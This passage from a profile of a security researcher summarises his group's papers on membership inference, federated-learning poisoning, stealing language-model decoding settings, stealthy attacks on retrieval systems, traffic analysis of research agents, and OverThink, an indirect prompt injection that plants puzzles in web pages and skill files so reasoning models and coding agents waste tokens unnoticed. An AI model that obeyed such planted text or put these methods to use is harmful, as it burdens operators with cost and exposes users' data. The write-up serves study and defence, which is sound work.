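In the reported results, the defence reduces the attack's accuracy almost to that of random guessing and lowers the model's accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. It also did far better than L2 regularization, a common method that penalises large parameters. On the shopping data, when both methods cut attack accuracy to 50.6%, the model was 70.1% accurate with the new defence and 32.1% accurate with L2 regularization.

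The last column is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to "guarantee" membership privacy, because the crude attack beats the reported one on every defended model. This is partly because Nasr and colleagues measured attack accuracy by averaging the probability that the attacker's network gave to the right answer. A network that gave the right answer a probability just above 50% every time would score just above 50%, even though all its guesses were correct. The defence did reduce leakage, but the attacker it trained against was weaker than a one-line rule. The defence also needed plenty of spare data. On the shopping data, cutting the reference set from 20,000 records to 1,000 raised the reported attack accuracy from 51.6% to 59.2%.

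Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) later found the defence weaker than a new one, SELENA. Their co-authors included Nasr, Houmansadr and Virat Shejwalkar, also at UMass Amherst. The paper, *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022.

With SELENA, the developer trains several models on random parts of the data instead of training against a particular attacker. Each record is left out of some models' training data. When a query matches a training record, SELENA combines the outputs of only the models that never trained on that record. The researchers prove that an attacker who submits each record just once then cannot do better than guessing. But an attacker who sends several specially made queries still can, and searching the training set for every query is slow. The developer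 therefore adds a second stage, the self-distillation in the paper's title, which trains one final model on the same records with the combined outputs as labels.

SELENA reduced accuracy by at most 3.9%, and it cut the attacker's advantage by a factor of up to 2.1 compared with adversarial regularization. Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks than the 2018 paper, including some that use only the model's predicted label and some designed to defeat SELENA. They had a reason to favour the new defence, though two of them had also designed adversarial regularization. SELENA's final model has no formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, does provide one, but it reduces accuracy much more.

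Neither attacks nor defences had prevailed by 2025. dblp lists an attack from Houmansadr's group in 2024, OSLO, which needs only a predicted label, and a defence in 2025, Diffence, which uses diffusion models. By then the group was also testing membership inference on systems that retrieve documents for a language model. The percentages above come from small classifiers and are a poor guide to how much current models leak.

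### What gradients add

Adversarial regularization assumed an attacker who sees only a model's outputs, but in federated learning every participant also has the model's parameters. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) examined how much more such a participant could learn. One of the National Science Foundation grants that funded DeepCorr also funded this study, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

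The researchers first tried using the outputs of the model's inner layers, but these did not help. On AlexNet, the attack was 74.6% accurate using the final output alone, and adding the outputs of the two preceding layers did not change that. Gradients worked better. A record's gradient measures how the model's error on that record would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the training records, which pushes their gradients towards zero, but it does not directly do this for other records. A large network has millions of parameters, so the gradient gives the attacker millions of numbers in which training records can differ from other records, even if the model's outputs for them look alike.

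Using gradients raised the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 73.4% on the shopping data and from 63.0% to 68.3% on the hospital records, but only from 74.2% to 75.1% on AlexNet. On DenseNet, the most accurate image model, it rose from 67.7% to 74.3%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting figure as 54.5%, which makes the gain look three times as large.) The attack reached only 64.3% on ResNet, an image model with a similar gap between training and test accuracy but far fewer parameters (1.7 million, against DenseNet's 25.6 million). Nasr and colleagues infer that attack accuracy depends on a model's capacity as well as its overfitting, which is plausible, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it.

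In these image tests the attacker already knew half of the training set, which is a generous assumption. A version of the attack also worked without it, reaching 71.2% on DenseNet when the attacker knew no members in advance.

The researchers then simulated federated learning with four participants. In each round, the participants send their parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result. A passive participant follows the rules and sees only the average, while a passive server sees what each participant sent.

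An active attacker changes its parameters before sending them, to increase the model's error on a target record. The error then drops sharply if another participant trains on that record, and stays high if nobody has it. A malicious server can also isolate one participant by withholding everyone else's contributions, so that the participant's model retains more information about its own data.

| Attacker | DenseNet | Purchase100 |
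|---|---|---|
| Passive participant | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Participant that raises the error | 76.7% | 69.8% |
| Passive server | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Server that raises the error | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| Server that isolates the target | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Server that does both | 87.3% | 82.5% |

On AlexNet, a passive participant's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. These results should therefore worry a handful of hospitals that train a model together more than the users of a phone keyboard with millions of participants. Adding participants does not give the same protection against the server, because it receives each contribution separately.

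### Two views of model poisoning

A participant who can alter updates to spy on others can also alter them to ruin the shared model. Servers can defend against such model poisoning by replacing the plain average of updates with a "robust" rule that discards or limits unusual ones. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr showed how to get around these rules.

Their attacker estimates the average honest update, picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of that average, and moves as far in that direction as the server's rule allows. To find the limit, the attacker tries a large step and then adjusts it by smaller and smaller amounts. One version works without knowing the rule, by keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If the honest updates were the single numbers 4, 5 and 6,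 the attacker could send 4 but not 3.9, and would send 4 from every device it controlled.

In one test on CIFAR10, a set of small images, two earlier attacks reduced the model's accuracy by 11.8 and 30.0 points, while the new attacks reduced it by about 45. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those furthest along it. With AlexNet on CIFAR10, it reduced the worst loss of accuracy from 36.8 points under existing rules to 6.1.

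A few months later, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such attacks hardly matter in practice. They concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice" even with defences that require few resources, and they counted their own earlier attack among the work that had relied on unrealistic assumptions. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

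| | *Manipulating the Byzantine* | *Back to the Drawing Board* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of devices the attacker controls | 20% by default | At most 0.01% for model poisoning |
| Devices in the system | Mostly 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 34,000 |
| Devices that take part in a round | Mostly all | 25 to 50 |

Earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could control 25% of devices. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. They allow a higher limit, 0.1%, for attackers who only corrupt the data on a device, because this does not require breaking into its software.

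Random selection provides most of the protection against malicious devices. If the server picks 50 devices per round and the attacker controls 0.01% of all devices, a malicious device takes part about once in 200 rounds. An attacker who controls 20% of 50 devices has ten taking part in every round.

Within the realistic limits, no attack reduced the accuracy of a system with a robust rule by more than about one point, even when the rule simply scaled down any update above a fixed size. Plain averaging held up less well than the paper's summary suggests. Model poisoning at 0.01% reduced accuracy on the shopping data from 85.4% to 76.4%. For a set of handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. The paper measures damage as the drop in the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, which assumes that the operator can recognise and keep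 the model's best version.

For small groups of banks or hospitals, the researchers tested only corrupted data, which had no effect. They ruled out model poisoning by arguing that such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software.

The two papers are compatible because the 2021 paper shows what an attacker with a large share of the devices could do, and the 2022 paper shows that few attackers will ever have such a share. But this reassurance depends on how effective the known attacks are. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks, including the one from 2021, for coordinating malicious updates within a round but not across rounds. An attack that builds up over many rounds might do more damage than the ones Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested.

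## Language model security and his research group, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 Houmansadr's group was also studying large language models. Companies usually offer them as online services, so an outsider can send text and read the reply but can't inspect the model or the software around it. In four papers from 2023 and 2025, he and his co-authors examined what an outsider could still find out or disrupt.

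### Recovering a provider's decoding settings

For each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and a separate decoding algorithm selects one. The simplest algorithm always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random, sometimes only from the *k* most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (nucleus sampling).

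Another setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The model gives each token a score. The odds of drawing one token over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. If the scores differ by 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 at temperature 1 and 7.39 to 1 at temperature 0.5.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may spend heavily on choosing these settings, because people have to read and rate the results. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* that comparing nine configurations, with 20 people rating 100 paragraphs from each, would cost $63,000. They wanted to know whether a competitor could recover the settings for much less.

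Their method compares the model's own probabilities with how often each token appears when the service answers the same prompt many times. The temperature τ is

τ = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) / ln(p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the model's probabilities for two tokens and p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ are their frequencies in the output. In the example above, ln 2.72 divided by ln 7.39 gives 0.5. Top-k and nucleus sampling do not upset the calculation, because they scale up all the remaining tokens by the same factor, which cancels out. That factor also gives away the nucleus setting. If a token has a probability of 0.30 after the correction for temperature but appears 40% of the time, the remaining tokens must account for about 0.30/0.40, or 75%, of the total.

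The researchers simulated 100 services with random settings and identified the decoding algorithm every time. On GPT-3, they estimated a temperature of 0.7 as 0.701 and a nucleus setting of 0.9 as 0.903, using 10,000 queries for each estimate. The method was less exact when a service combined top-k with nucleus sampling; in one test it estimated *k* as 35 instead of 40. The most complicated case needed about 400,000 short queries, which cost between $0.80 and $40 depending on the version of GPT-3.

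The attacker must know the model's own probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens. OpenAI supplied these for GPT-3, and an attacker can approximate them if a product uses an unmodified public model, but a company that has retrained its model is harder to attack. Naseh and colleagues also ran all their tests on set-ups they had built themselves. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), including Houmansadr's former student Milad Nasr, worked on the same problem in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* and tested live services such as ChatGPT.

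The study of decoding algorithms was one of 17 papers to win a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS 2023, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Best Paper Awards*. Houmansadr's web page lists the award without naming the paper.

### Membership inference on retrieval systems

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to connect a language model to their own documents. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the most relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The answers may reveal whether a particular document is in the database, even though the model never trains on these documents and so can't leak them through its parameters. This makes RAG a new setting for membership inference.

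Earlier attacks were easy to spot because they used odd requests, such as pasting in a passage and asking whether it appeared in the model's context. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) set up a detector based on GPT-4o, which flagged between 63% and 100% of the queries from six earlier attacks but only 1.2% of the queries from their own attack. A commercial detector, Lakera, flagged 5% of their queries and 12.6% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot.

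Their Interrogation Attack uses 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions about details in the target document. A language model that has the document prepares the correct answers, and the attacker compares these with the system's replies:

S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" replies) / number of questions

The score includes a penalty λ for refusals because a system without the document often declines to answer. If λ were 0.5, a system with 24 correct answers and 2 refusals would score 0.77, and one with 12 correct answers and 12 refusals would score 0.2.

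The researchers tested the attack on three public collections of scientific and medical texts, using 1,000 documents inside the database and 1,000 outside it for each collection. The system reworded every question before answering, as many real systems do. The table gives the range across four language models. The accuracy column uses a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the documents outside the database, and the last column uses a stricter one that wrongly flags 1%.

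| Collection | Accuracy | Share of members found at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 91–95% | 51–90% |
| TREC-COVID | 84–91% | 26–52% |
| SCIDOCS | 94–96% | 67–91% |

The new attack was more accurate than the earlier attacks in every combination. At the stricter threshold, however, an older attack that asks the system to fill in missing words found more members in two of the collections with Llama 3.1 as the model. The older attack would be of little use against an operator with a detector, since Lakera flagged 97% of its queries.

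The stricter threshold matters most to an attacker who is testing many documents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate documents are in a database. An attack that finds half of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would return 5 correct matches and about 10 false ones. The threshold matters less to someone checking a single document, such as a publisher who suspects that a service is using its article.

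False matches arise when the model already knows the answers or the database holds a similar document. Naseh and colleagues removed near-copies of the outside documents before testing, which an attacker can't do to a real database. The attack also works poorly on short or generic documents, which don't contain enough detail for 30 distinctive questions. It costs less than two cents per document. It is hard to defend against because the questions look normal, and making the system answer them badly would defeat the system's main purpose.

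### OverThink

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Providers charge for this text by the token, so a company that offers a chatbot free or for a flat fee has to pay for any unnecessary reasoning.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, showed that an outsider can raise the cost of using a model by planting a puzzle in a web page or file that the model will read. The model solves the puzzle and then answers the user's question as usual, so the user has little reason to notice. Attackers usually plant text to change what a model says or does, a technique known as indirect prompt injection, but this attack aims to increase the cost without changing the answer.

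Three reasoning models used about 21,000 tokens on average for a Sudoku but about 8,900 for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is harder for people. The researchers think long tasks with many small, checkable steps use more tokens because the model keeps checking its work and backtracking. For most tests, they used a planning puzzle of this kind and had another language model search for versions that took longer.

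They tested nine models on questions about facts and on longer reasoning problems. The headline result is a 46-fold increase in the tokens OpenAI's o1 used on simple reading questions. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on each of the five tasks, and the increase was largest on the reading questions because it normally needed only 160 tokens for them. DeepSeek-R1 used at most about twice as many tokens as usual on the reasoning problems.

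GPT-5's token use rose from 560 to 3,610 per question on one set of factual questions. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote, this adds only about three cents per question. A service answering a million such questions would pay about $30,000 extra, and its users would wait longer.

Nearly all the answers kept to the user's question and did not mention the puzzle, but the claim that they stay correct needs qualification. On the reasoning problems, accuracy fell in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and the average drop across all 27 was about three points. An individual user would not notice a drop that small, but an operator who tracks accuracy might.

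A later version of the paper added coding agents, which write and test software. The researchers put the puzzle in code, in README files, and in "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. Skill files had the largest effect:

| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Increase | Other output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 → 795 | 4.3× | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code | 225 → 622 | 2.8× | 2,495 → 10,545 |
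| OpenCode | 722 → 9,175 | 12.7× | 182 → 389 |

All the resulting programs passed their tests. The largest increase for coding agents is 17-fold in the abstract but 12.7-fold in the results and conclusion. For Codex and Claude Code, reasoning tokens are only a small part of the added cost, because the agents also wrote extra files to solve the puzzle.

Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. On the same factual questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

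Kumar and colleagues call existing defences largely ineffective. The three commercial and open-source detectors they tried flagged nothing, but paraphrasing the retrieved text eliminated the increase from a general-purpose puzzle and cut the increase from one tailored to the page to 1.5-fold. Accuracy, however, fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. The accuracy figures are all multiples of ten, so the test probably used few questions. The researchers also suggest that an operator could use the user's question alone to decide how much reasoning to allow, before the model reads any outside text, but they leave this mostly untested.

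Five of the seven researchers also worked on *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), which is about protecting websites by slowing down AI agents that scrape or overload them.

### Traffic analysis of research agents

Houmansadr returned to an older subject of his, traffic analysis, in a study of research agents, which are programs that answer a question by searching the web and reading many pages. Some people run an agent on their own computer to keep their questions private. The agent still has to contact websites, and an Internet provider or employer can usually see the sites' names because ordinary DNS lookups and the SNI field are unencrypted.

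Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that an agent visits 70 to 140 domains in a short time for a single question. They tested whether an observer could infer the question from the list of domains. The observer first runs a similar agent on other questions, then shows a language model five of those questions with their domain lists and has it guess the question behind a new list.

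Exact wording doesn't matter much to a snooper, so GPT-4 rated each guess from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the original question's purpose, type of source, subject and level of detail. On 20 test questions with an open-source agent called GPT Researcher, the guesses averaged 0.77 for purpose, 0.735 for type of source and 0.52 for subject, compared with 0.585, 0.615 and 0.43 on another set of questions.

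According to the abstract, the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. This figure is an average rating on a generous scale, not the share of questions recovered. Guesses based on only 2% of the domains, or one or two per question, still scored 0.345 for purpose and 0.41 for type of source. The main tests took the domain lists from the agents' own records. The researchers used real network traffic, including advertisements and trackers, only for AutoGen, where the ratings fell to 0.565 and 0.625.

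Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the guesses. DeepCorr used only packet timings and sizes, but in this attack most of the information came from the domain names. The attack would therefore be much weaker against someone who encrypts both DNS lookups and the SNI field. Jeong and colleagues assume that the user encrypts neither and does not use a VPN or Tor.

They then tried to profile users over a week, using 35 invented personas, each with 32 recorded traits such as age, religion and political views. A language model wrote three to five questions per persona for each of seven sessions, with five of the traits deliberately included. The observer's guesses scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 traits for most personas, and on 19 for the most exposed. Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90, but most adults are not veterans, so an observer who always guessed "no"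 on veteran status would usually be right.

As a defence, the agent can research decoy questions at the same time. One decoy cut the rating for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five cut it to 0.565. Decoys protected traits less, and did not protect habits and other behaviour. Visiting fewer sites is an option with less overhead. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the domains, the rating for purpose also fell to 0.61, while a language model rated the finished reports almost as good as before (8.54 against 8.55). Jeong and colleagues conclude that only a VPN or an anonymity network gives robust protection. According to UMass Amherst, the USENIX Security Symposium accepted the study for 2026.

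### Other work on AI

Naseh's *Selected Publications* lists a 2026 paper with Houmansadr at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. Leaderboards are public rankings that people use to choose a model, so a harmful model that climbs one could reach many users. In a 2025 workshop paper, the same six researchers found that text-to-image models leave identifiable signatures in their pictures, and considered what this means for leaderboard security.

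Two other projects connect with Houmansadr's earlier research. *R1dacted* (2025) examines censorship built into DeepSeek's R1 model. One of its co-authors, Mingshi Wu of GFW Report, also studied the Great Firewall with Houmansadr. *VidStamp* (2025), listed in Teymoorianfard's *Publications*, is a watermark for AI-generated video. Houmansadr's first papers, 20 years earlier, were also about hidden marks in video.

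### The lab, the group and the DARPA awards

Houmansadr leads the UMass AI Security Lab with Eugene Bagdasarian, an assistant professor who also works part-time at Google on the privacy and security of agents. Bagdasarian co-authored *OverThink* and the research-agent study, and trained at Cornell Tech under Vitaly Shmatikov, who co-authored *The Parrot is Dead* with Houmansadr. Houmansadr and Bagdasarian jointly advise two doctoral students, June Jeong and Dzung Pham. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports Bagdasarian's group and helped pay for the research-agent study.

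The lab runs a one-credit seminar on the security and privacy of generative AI. Students attend talks by invited researchers and write two critiques. UMass Amherst AI Security's spring 2025 schedule lists speakers from OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Nasr, who was by then at Google.

In December 2026 the SPIN Research Group listed 11 doctoral students, including six working on AI who had all joined between 2021 and 2023. The two students who joined in 2026 work on network security, and a postdoctoral researcher who arrived that year works on AI, web and browser security. The group's earlier doctoral graduates went to Microsoft, Google, Oracle Labs, DeepMind and Snap. The 2026 graduate is listed with "LinkedIn", which may be a link to a profile rather than an employer. Hadi Zolfaghari, who helped design CDNReaper and MassBrowser as a master's student, went to Google.

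Houmansadr's two awards from DARPA, the US defence research agency, were for work on censorship. The 2022 Young Faculty Award supported his use of game theory to anticipate censors' moves. In UMass Amherst's *The Scientist Finding Internet Freedom in Games*, he said that the existing contest "is always in favor of the censors", who have more money and better tools. The 2024 Director's Award extended his work on the Great Firewall. According to UMass Amherst's *Housmansadr Continues Work to Support Digital Freedom*, he was to develop a theoretical foundation for that work using game theory, artificial intelligence and computational theory. Northeastern University's *Shrivastava Receives DARPA Director’s Fellowship* describes the Director's award as recognition for top performers in the Young Faculty programme.

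Houmansadr also lists himself as an associate chair of two major security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy from 2025 to 2027 and NDSS in 2026. He was an associate editor of the journal *IEEE TDSC* from 2021 to 2025, and sits on the advisory council of the Open Technology Fund, which finances tools for Internet freedom. His listed interviews and public talks are mostly about Internet freedom, online safety and malware, and no entry mentions AI regulation. The talks include a 2023 keynote at BANDS, a workshop on attacks that hide backdoors in machine learning models.
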